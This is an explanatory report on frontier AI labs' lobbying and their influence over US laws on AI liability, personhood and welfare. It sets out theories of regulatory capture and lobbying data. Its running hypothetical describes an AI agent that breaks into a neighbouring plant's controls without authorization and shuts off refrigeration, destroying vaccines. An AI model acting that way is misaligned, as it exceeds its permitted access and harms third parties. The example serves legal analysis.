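# Frontier AI Labs' Political Influence over Laws on AI Liability, Personhood and Welfare

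## The companies and the laws in dispute

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, a division of Google. As their products have spread, these companies have come to take part regularly in lawmaking in Congress, the US states and the European Union. They do this mainly by lobbying, which means contacting lawmakers or officials directly to influence their decisions. Some of the industry's money also goes to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

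Much of the argument is about liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A newer and smaller body of law concerns whether AI systems can themselves hold rights and duties, and whether anyone owes them protection. Critics of the labs warn of regulatory capture, in which a special interest steers law or regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Defenders answer that lawmakers cannot write sound rules for this technology without hearing from the people who build it.

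### The labs and their backers

Recent legislation defines frontier AI developers by computing power and revenue. In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, the bill would count as a "frontier model" any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and would limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with gross revenue above $50 million. State laws use much the same computing threshold but apply a revenue test only to a higher tier of "large" developers, and very few companies qualify under either approach.

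The worry about "concentration of power" in AI is usually that a few companies, and the handful of people who run them, hold resources that many others depend on and cannot readily build for themselves. Money is the easiest of these resources to measure. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale ever (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, compared with $3.8 trillion for Microsoft and $3.6 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but investors were reportedly valuing it at $1.25 trillion in early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

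Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has grown at an almost unprecedented rate. AI companies often quote a "run rate", which projects the sales of a recent short period over a full year. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, in a filing summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which names no source for the figure. Those figures total roughly $131 billion. The research group Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) put the combined figure at about $30 billion at the start of the year. When sales are rising, a run rate is higher than the revenue a company has booked over the past year. Anthropic booked $33.24 billion in the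 first nine months of 2026, according to press reports collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

Computing power is the harder resource for a newcomer to match. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to pay about half of that by the end of 2030. It does not have this money yet. The company still loses money under standard accounting rules, as do OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

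The labs also have financial and commercial ties to much larger technology firms. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Amazon holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.8%. Chip and cloud suppliers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI products that compete with them. Google therefore has interests in AI bills as a lab and as a supplier to and part-owner of a rival lab, and these interests may conflict.

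*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while a separate trust can elect or remove a majority of the board. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public-benefit corporations, which pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Ortutay describes how that pledge works at companies of this size as "uncharted territory". The pledge allows a lab to support a law that costs its investors money but does not require it to. For anyone worried about concentrated power, Anthropic's voting structure has both a benefit and a risk, because it shields the founders from investors who want quick profits and also from investors who might restrain them.

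### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The liability rules are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a lab sells access to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. A property manager uses the agent to cut an industrial estate's energy bills. The agent gains unauthorized access to the controls of a cold-storage plant next door and switches off the refrigeration to save energy, ruining $200 million worth of equipment and vaccines. The plant's owner has no contract with the lab or the manager, so the owner is legally a third party.

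**Negligence** is the default rule in most US accident cases. The owner must prove that the lab or the manager owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. For example, the lab may have skipped a test that other developers run, or the manager may have left the agent unsupervised for a week. Evidence of a skipped test would be in the lab's own files, so the owner would need court-ordered disclosure to get it and experts to interpret it. AI Frontiers' commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that when an advanced agent does harm of its own accord, it may be difficult to trace fault to any particular person or company.

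If a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the lab and 40% to the manager, their shares are $120 million and $80 million. But suppose the manager has only $30 million, insurance included. Some states let a victim collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, in which case the lab covers the missing $50 million and pays $170 million in all. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the plant's owner absorbs that $50 million. And if the owner cannot prove that anyone was careless, the owner bears the entire $200 million. (The case involves spoiled goods for a reason: US courts often reject negligence claims by strangers who have suffered a purely financial loss, such as a week of missed sales.)

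**Strict liability** applies whether or not the defendant was at fault. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives. The owner would need to prove only that the rule covers the lab's activity, that the agent caused the damage, and how much the damage cost. The lab would then pay $200 million however careful it had been. US courts have no settled practice of treating AI development this way, so a legislature would probably have to extend the rule. Supporters say this would give labs a reason to take precautions that no court could have known to demand. Critics object that it would also make labs pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which may discourage useful products as well as reckless ones.

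**Product liability** makes the manufacturer, and often the sellers, pay for harm from a defective product, including harm to bystanders. Lawyers commonly call it a form of strict liability, but in cases about faulty design it closely resembles negligence. In many states the owner would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the loss, such as a permission check that stops the agent at the boundary of any system its user does not control. If the claim succeeded, the lab would owe the full $200 million. The owner must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. AI Frontiers notes that it is still unsettled whether the law should regard AI as a product, a service, a platform or something else. If the court chose "service", the owner would have to go back to negligence. The manager, who used the agent but did not sell it, would face a negligence claim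 either way.

A **safe harbour** is a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. A statute might, for example, protect any lab that has published a safety plan and passed an outside audit, unless the lab acted recklessly. To recover money from the lab, the owner would then have to prove that it missed a condition or was reckless; proving ordinary carelessness would not be enough. If the owner failed, they would collect only the manager's $30 million and lose the other $170 million. A milder statute might cap what a compliant lab owes, or tell courts to presume that it took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The amount the owner recovers in a case like this one can therefore differ by more than $100 million between two bills that both offer a "safe harbour".

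**Preemption**, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same matter, determines which of the other rules a court may use but does not itself decide who pays. If the plant is in a state that has passed a strict liability statute for AI developers, a federal law could displace that statute without putting another compensation rule in its place. The owner would then have to prove negligence. If the federal law also displaced negligence claims, the owner might recover nothing from the lab.

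The preemption clause in the Great American AI Act draft would, for three years, stop states from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. It would spare laws of general applicability and laws on what happens after a model's release. An ordinary negligence suit looks safe, because the duty of care applies to everyone. It is less clear whether the strict liability statute would survive. The lab would argue that a special rule for developers regulates development, and the owner would reply that the statute applies only once a released agent does damage. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes of this kind, since many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. The draft would also impose federal duties on the labs, including outside audits and safety reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those fines would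 go to the government and would not compensate the plant owner for the vaccines.

At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in about $220 million a day, which is more than the whole loss in this example. The same loss could bankrupt the plant's owner. A lab therefore has more at stake in the rule that would govern thousands of claims, or one disaster a hundred times larger, than in any single verdict of this size.

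### Persons, minds and welfare

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do corporations, which can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. AI systems do not have it. A system is conscious if it has experiences, and researchers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious. A being has moral status if its interests matter ethically for their own sake, as most people think a dog's do. AI welfare refers to the interests an AI system would have if it could be harmed or benefited for its own sake, and to protecting those interests.

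The law already separates legal personhood from the capacity to feel. A corporation is a legal person, though nobody supposes that it feels anything, while US law generally treats animals as property but still punishes cruelty to them. A legislature could likewise forbid the gratuitous abuse of AI systems without letting them open bank accounts. It could also let an AI system hold money to pay for the damage it does without deciding whether the system has experiences. A statute declaring that AI systems are not conscious would bind judges but would not resolve the scientific question.

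Lawmakers have nonetheless tended to bundle these ideas together, most visibly in exclusion bills, which bar AI systems from legal personhood, declare them not conscious, or both. Commentary in AI Frontiers opposes these bills as premature and argues that the recent ones confuse corporate personhood with human personhood.

Personhood also affects who pays. Suppose the law made the agent in the cold-storage case a person, and the agent owned $5 million. The plant's owner could sue it and collect that money. Whether the owner could recover the other $195 million would depend on whether the same law kept the lab and the manager liable. The scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the legal system hold them accountable. A commentary in AI Frontiers adds that a court might punish such an agent by cutting off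 its access to computing power. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such penalties would change an AI system's behaviour, and that a badly written law could let the humans behind the system escape responsibility. Refusing personhood would prevent them from avoiding responsibility in that way, but the owner would still have to prove that a human or company was at fault.

### How a bill becomes law, and what lobbying reports show

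A federal bill starts when a member of the House or the Senate introduces it. Sponsors sometimes circulate a discussion draft first, as Obernolte and Trahan did. The bill goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Those that do must pass both chambers in identical form, and in the Senate most need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. State legislatures follow a similar process, with a governor in the president's place. Members can also attach a proposal to a larger bill and later remove it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget package.

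Lobbyists can work at every stage, and their earliest work is the hardest for outsiders to see. Much of the effect of the preemption clause described above depends on the word "development". If someone outside Congress suggested that word before the sponsors published their draft, there might be no public record of it.

Public information about companies' federal lobbying comes mainly from reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A company with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on federal lobbying, the threshold since January 2025, and must then file a report every quarter. The report lists the company's total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, the names of its lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. Outside lobbying firms file similar reports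 for each client. Twice a year, registered companies and lobbyists also report certain political contributions.

The reports do not have to state which side the company took. A lab that wanted the Great American AI Act to override more state law could file the same line as a lab that wanted the preemption clause deleted, naming only the bill and the two chambers. Companies also do not have to identify the officials they met, disclose any text they proposed, or divide their total among the bills they list, so a reader cannot tell whether a bill took up most of the quarter's lobbying or one telephone call. The report need not name an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company, because that employee does not count as a lobbyist.

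Two labs that report the same federal lobbying total may have spent the money on different activities, because companies can choose between two definitions of lobbying. The act's definition leaves out advertising aimed at the public and testimony at open hearings. It also leaves out lobbying in the states, which falls under separate state rules that vary widely. The tax code's definition includes state lobbying and some appeals to the public.

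## Four views of the labs' influence

People disagree sharply about the purpose and effect of the labs' lobbying spending. Some critics believe the labs want to avoid paying for the harm their systems cause. Others believe the labs welcome demanding safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Anthropic and its defenders hold that a company that understands the dangers should press for binding rules and spend money to get them. Some observers doubt that company money decides much, because voters, rival firms and party conflict often obstruct it.

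More than one of these views can be partly true. A lab could seek a safe harbour from lawsuits and also support a licensing rule that burdens its competitors. But the views lead to different remedies, since people who fear that labs are escaping responsibility usually want stricter statutes, while those more worried about labs shutting out rivals often want fewer statutes.

### Escaping responsibility

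Much of this argument goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, rejecting the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. One of his examples was the US oil import quotas, which raised the country's bill for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry as much.

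Stigler argues that voters put up with this because a policy that harms most people slightly is not worth the time it would take them to discover and fight it. The industry has enough at stake to pay for campaigns and persuasion, and a legislator who refuses several large industries can expect them to back a more cooperative replacement.

Liability law fits this pattern well. Suppose a statute moved $1 billion a year in accident costs from five labs to the American public. The labs would gain an average of $200 million each, and the public would lose an average of about $3 per person. In practice, a few people, like the owner of the ruined cold-storage plant, would bear most of the losses. But nobody knows who those people will be while the legislature is writing the statute, so they have no reason to organize until it is too late to change the rule that governs their case.

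Stigler wrote mostly about industries that seek regulation, whereas this view concerns companies that want less of it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss named the second pattern "corrosive capture". In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (ProMarket, 2022), Carpenter describes one form of it, in which lawmakers intend a rule to serve the public but a captured agency weakens it when interpreting or applying it.

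Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than heavy ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. In 15 of the interviews, experts cited agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. A lab might publish a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as the starting point for a statute, or warn that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. A former congressional staff member said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, which they know much better than the people questioning them.

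Most interviewees nonetheless did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI already reflected capture. They were speaking in early 2024, when there was very little AI law to capture. The sample was also small and recruited partly through referrals, so it is better evidence of what informed people fear than of how often capture happens.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends the argument from lobbying to the labs' safety research. It describes a loop in which labs promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, and present those tests as rigorous enough to rely on. The labs also describe the science of testing as young, which gives them a reason to ask for more research before lawmakers pass binding rules. Industry money supports some of that research, and the results make the voluntary promises look more credible. Anthropic's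 chief executive, Dario Amodei, used part of this reasoning in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. He wrote that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticizes much of the industry for fighting SB 1047 hard even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

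Yew and Judge also point out that labs increasingly use AI systems instead of people to supervise and test other AI systems, which can leave no obvious person to blame when a safety check fails. The owner of the cold-storage plant might discover, for example, that another model had approved the agent for release. A court would probably still ask whether the lab was careless to rely on that model. Automation could therefore make negligence harder to prove, but the lab could still be sued.

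Yew and Judge examine how the safety techniques can help a company politically, whatever its staff intend. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect people. They document companies making these arguments to lawmakers, but they do not trace any particular weakening of liability law to those arguments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The paper has a similar limit, because listing the methods does not show how often they work.

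The main objection is that weak laws have other causes. The economist Andrei Shleifer, writing in ProMarket's collection, attributes many bad policies to ideology, ignorance or officials' narrow goals. A senator may oppose strict liability only because she thinks it would delay useful medicines. If she is right, the lighter rule is good policy even if the labs wanted it. Wei and colleagues themselves regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

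Critics of the labs reply that the senator's beliefs about AI may have come from the companies. This is plausible, but it can be almost impossible to refute, because a legislator who resisted the lobbyists and then agreed with them independently would look just like one who gave in. Narrower versions of the claim are easier to test. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to see whether companies dominate the technical evidence that regulators receive. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. Private meetings may work differently,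 and they leave no comparable record.

### Shutting out rivals

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged a Senate panel to create an agency to license the most capable models. Critics saw this as a market leader asking the government to keep out competitors.

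The suspicion fits Stigler's proposal that every industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new competitors. He explained the oil quotas this way. Existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with newcomers, but a quota kept its value for the firms that held it. He also pointed out that the federal Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. Industries used safety and technical rules to hold back competitors too. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

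A rule can favour large firms even if it protects the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the expense of complying with the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. AI rules could have a similar effect. If an audit regime cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with little more than an hour's revenue at its October 2026 run rate. A company with revenue of $60 million, just above the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft, would need a sixth of its annual sales.

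Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have a more specific complaint about laws that would make developers responsible for controlling their models after release. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off, so it might be able to comply. An open-weight developer often cannot do this, and users can remove its safeguards, so it might have to stop publishing its models. Yew and Judge recount that the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to write exceptions for open-source models into SB 1047. They add that Meta had its own reasons to want a broad definition of "open source", since it described its Llama models that way while others disputed the label.

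Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, makes the most detailed case against a central AI regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do. Regular contact can be enough to cause this, even without corruption. He also warns that a fixed technical threshold covers more firms as the technology advances, eventually including small ones that cannot cope with the rules.

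Yet Ball's chief worry is lobbying by well-organized groups other than the labs. He expects AI to threaten the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and others. He argues that a single regulator would give all of them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's work. He writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades.

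Under his alternative, private bodies authorized and overseen by government would certify labs that choose to take part. In return, those labs would be protected from tort claims (claims for negligence and other wrongful harm) over their customers' misuse of a model. This might not protect the lab in the cold-storage case, where the agent broke into the plant's controls without being told to. But when a customer does misuse a model, the victim might be able to collect only from a criminal without assets. Someone worried about labs escaping responsibility could therefore see the proposal as an example of that danger, even though it was meant to avoid the other one.

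Some people who want fewer AI laws would not reduce liability. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that technology-specific statutes tend to entrench large companies and that legislators cannot foresee enough to write them well. He prefers the general rules that courts already apply, including negligence, and would preserve the plant owner's existing claim.

The history of earlier industries counts against the idea that incumbents usually ask for such barriers. Carpenter notes that the established drug companies that stood to gain most from the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "fought these laws tooth and nail". Moss and Carpenter find the old view that powerful firms always use regulators to keep out competitors "increasingly difficult to reconcile with the world as it is". Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned using AI policy to affect competition.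 One of them dismissed the idea, arguing that a company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can also pay for compliance.

Ball and Dickinson could answer that a rule can create a barrier without anyone intending it. Carpenter has shown mathematically that an unbiased regulator may still favour older firms, because it has more data on them and so less reason to doubt them. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want their existing practices made law, which would force competitors to match them without requiring the large companies to spend more. The cost of a rule matters to small developers whatever its sponsors intended. But an accusation like Sacks's is about intent, so evidence of cost alone cannot support it.

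### Pressing for rules from the inside

Anthropic gives a different reason for seeking influence. As Hashim (2026) describes it in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a large part of Anthropic's theory for years has been that a company at the forefront of AI gets "a seat at the table in Washington" and can argue there for laws strong enough to address the most serious risks.

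Amodei made the case for legislation in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that voluntary precautions are not enough because commercial pressure is strong and the least careful company can endanger everyone. A lab that spends six extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not, and a law that binds every lab removes that disadvantage. Amodei favoured starting with rules that make labs disclose their safety practices, and adding stricter ones if the evidence of danger grows.

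The same reasoning applies to political spending. If companies that oppose regulation spend heavily and those that favour it stay out, legislators will mostly hear one side. On this view, a company that declines to lobby leaves the decision to the companies that still do, rather than to neutral experts. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, and justified it partly by citing the much larger resources of groups that oppose those safeguards.

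Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed accepted that this motive can be real. One thought some companies could sincerely put public health and safety first. Another agreed that some support for regulation is genuine but warned that more self-interested companies can co-opt it, on purpose or by accident.

However, Anthropic's interests may change what it is willing to ask for. When *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers, Hashim judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and saw in it Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". More generally, a lab's influence depends on staying at the frontier, which takes enormous sums of other people's money. A company with Anthropic's computing bills therefore has strong reasons to dislike a law that could delay its next model, and to use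 its influence cautiously.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded to the criticism by saying that the draft's language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. A broader defence is that critics should compare what Anthropic supports with the law Congress would pass if Anthropic said nothing, rather than with the law they would like. That is a fair point, but nobody can observe what Congress would have passed, so the defence is about as hard to test as the accusation that companies have shaped a senator's beliefs.

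It is hard to judge a lab's motives from its public statements. Yew and Judge read Amodei's 2024 remark about legislating too early as a way to postpone binding rules, but it could equally be an honest judgement about an immature science. Amodei also said at the time that government could usefully push companies to develop that science. A sincere lab and a calculating one might both support a mild disclosure law, since it would cost them little. Support for a law that would cost a lab more than its rivals, or expose it to large damages in court, would be much better evidence of sincerity.

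### Limits on what money can do

Each of the arguments so far assumes that a determined lab can change the law. The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in ProMarket's collection, thinks industry "loses far more often than Stigler supposed". After the Supreme Court ruled against a union in 1908, for example, public anger led to the Clayton Act of 1914, which freed unions from an important antitrust law and let the government challenge more mergers. Businesses lost on both points despite having ample money. Epstein argues that popular pressure can overwhelm even a well-organized industry once an issue becomes notorious.

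Recent AI politics gives this view some support. Several large technology companies reportedly wanted a ten-year pause on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Labs also do not lobby as a bloc. Anthropic opposed the pause, and open-weight developers want exemptions that closed labs do not need.

The government can also be an adversary. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that in March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute. Anthropic could afford to go to court, but its wealth had not prevented the designation.

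Stigler never claimed that every large industry gets what it wants. He found that states with more livestock per rural resident began licensing veterinarians later. Most occupations that seek licences sell to the general public, whose members barely notice a slightly higher price, but veterinarians sold mainly to livestock farmers, who had a reason to notice and the means to organize resistance. Some groups have similar reasons and means to resist the labs on AI liability. Plaintiffs' lawyers earn their living from claims like the plant owner's, and insurers may have to pay when a policyholder cannot recover from a lab.

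Epstein admits that on issues too small to attract public attention, industry groups can obtain minor changes to a statute that have major consequences, and that they can weaken a popular law after the public has moved on. Liability law is full of such details. Voters may well notice whether Congress passes an AI bill, but few will notice whether its safe harbour requires a company to have acted reasonably or only to have avoided recklessness, though a victim's compensation may depend on it. A famous defeat like the 99-to-1 vote is therefore weak evidence about whether industry groups can change details like these.

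The limits on the labs' influence may be even weaker for laws on AI personhood and welfare, because no large profession earns its living from those questions. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, they will be unable to vote, donate or hire a lobbyist. People might advocate for them, as they have for animals, but a theory of politics based only on voters and money would predict very little protection.

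### Carpenter's test for capture

The word "capture" appears throughout these disputes. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. People often apply the word to decisions they opposed. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that groups that didn't get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about AI capture for much the same reason.

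Carpenter and Moss, quoted by Wallach, define capture more strictly, as occurring when regulation, in law or in application, is repeatedly shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest, show that the industry sought a departure from it, and show that the law shifted as a result.

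The standard definition of capture requires a conception of the public interest (Engstrom 2013), but people easily skip the step of defining one. AI policy has no agreed conception. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness and fairness, which can conflict with one another. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the purposes of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency is applying an existing law, but it helps less when the dispute is over what a new AI statute should contain. One practical substitute is to compare a bill with existing law, such as ordinary negligence, and ask who would pay more or less. This identifies winners and losers, though someone must still argue that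 the change is bad.

Carpenter sees a logical error in Stigler's claim that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". His model of the unbiased regulator shows that older firms can benefit from a rule that nobody designed for them. He and his colleagues later found that this model fitted the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's theory did. Evidence of intent has to come from something other than a rule's effects, such as a company's proposed amendments, its letters to lawmakers or the testimony of people who were present.

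The last step is to work out what the law would have been without the lobbying, since a law may match a company's wishes for other reasons. In 2021 Google asked European lawmakers to make clear that the EU's AI Act did not cover open-source software, and the final text exempts free and open-source AI systems, except in some higher-risk uses. But non-profit groups and independent programmers also wanted an exemption, and legislators may have favoured one without hearing from Google. An accuser would need evidence that Google's lobbying changed the result, such as an earlier draft without the exemption and a record of who asked for the change. They would also have to explain why exempting open-source software harms the public, and many researchers would deny that it does.

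Carpenter's standard is demanding, and he says that his call for "rigid empirical criteria" has drawn criticism, mainly from the regulatory left. The critics' concern is reasonable, because lobbying reports reveal so little that real capture could easily go unproven. Failure to prove capture is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a law is free of it. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, so a bill can be partly the work of an industry and partly a response to public demand. And a lab may have a large effect on a statute without capturing it, if it moved the law toward the public interest.

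### The facts on which the views part

Evidence could narrow several of these disagreements:

1. What do labs ask for in private? If their confidential drafts and amendments consistently reduce what they would owe to victims, while their public statements favour regulation, that would support the charge that they are escaping responsibility. Private requests as strict as the public ones would support Anthropic's account of its own motives.

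2. Who bears the cost of AI safety rules? The argument about shutting out rivals needs evidence that smaller or open-weight developers leave the market, or never enter it, because of those rules rather than the price of computing power. The accusation that labs planned this needs separate evidence.

3. Will a safety-minded lab support a law that hurts it? The most informative cases are bills that would expose the lab to large damages or delay its own products, especially if its rivals would suffer less.

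4. Does lobbying change the text, and in which clauses? Those who stress the limits of money would expect companies to lose many prominent fights. They would be wrong about liability if companies regularly lost those fights and then won the definitions, exemptions and safe harbours.

5. Who remains responsible under laws on AI personhood? A statute that made an AI system answerable for damage and released its developer would suit a lab trying to avoid paying. It would matter a great deal whether any lab had asked for one.

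## How money, staff and knowledge give a lab influence

A lab that wants to influence a statute has to reach the people writing it, preferably before they settle on the wording. Paid lobbying gets so much attention partly because it leaves better records than any other method. Labs also explain their technology to lawmakers, hire former officials, fund outside groups, testify at hearings, sell their models to government agencies and occasionally threaten to leave the jurisdiction.

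### Paid lobbying

Lobbyists keep a company in regular contact with the offices that handle its issues. The company can then learn about a clause while there is still time to change it, and staff in those offices already know whom to call with questions about it. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counts the lobbyists working for Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports 307 in the first quarter of 2026, and its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports 324 in the second. Thirty-one of the 324 worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so competitors sometimes share lobbyists.

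Issue One also reports that while senators were negotiating over the Kids Online Safety Act, Meta tried to insert a clause giving the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. The clause was aimed at thousands of lawsuits by children and families. Issue One wants stricter laws for technology companies, so this is an opponent's account. If it is accurate, the clause would have stopped many families from collecting damages.

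The table below gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the annual totals come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The 2025 totals for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The quarterly figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

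| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.2 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 17.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 | n/a |
| Google | 12.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | n/a |
| Microsoft | 9.5 | 9.4 | about 2.4 | 2.7 | n/a |
| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | about 1.2 | 1.25 | n/a |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.2 | n/a |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 | n/a |
| Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together | 3.1 | 11.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 7.5 (POGO's count) |

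Several entries are approximate. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from the second-quarter growth rate in The Next Web, and Nvidia's is inferred from Axios' report that its spending held steady. Anthropic's 2024 total comes from PowerMap (2026), a weak source whose "2024" numbers for the larger companies match other outlets' numbers for 2025. Issue One's totals for Alphabet ($5.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, for example) are higher than the table's totals for Google, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries.

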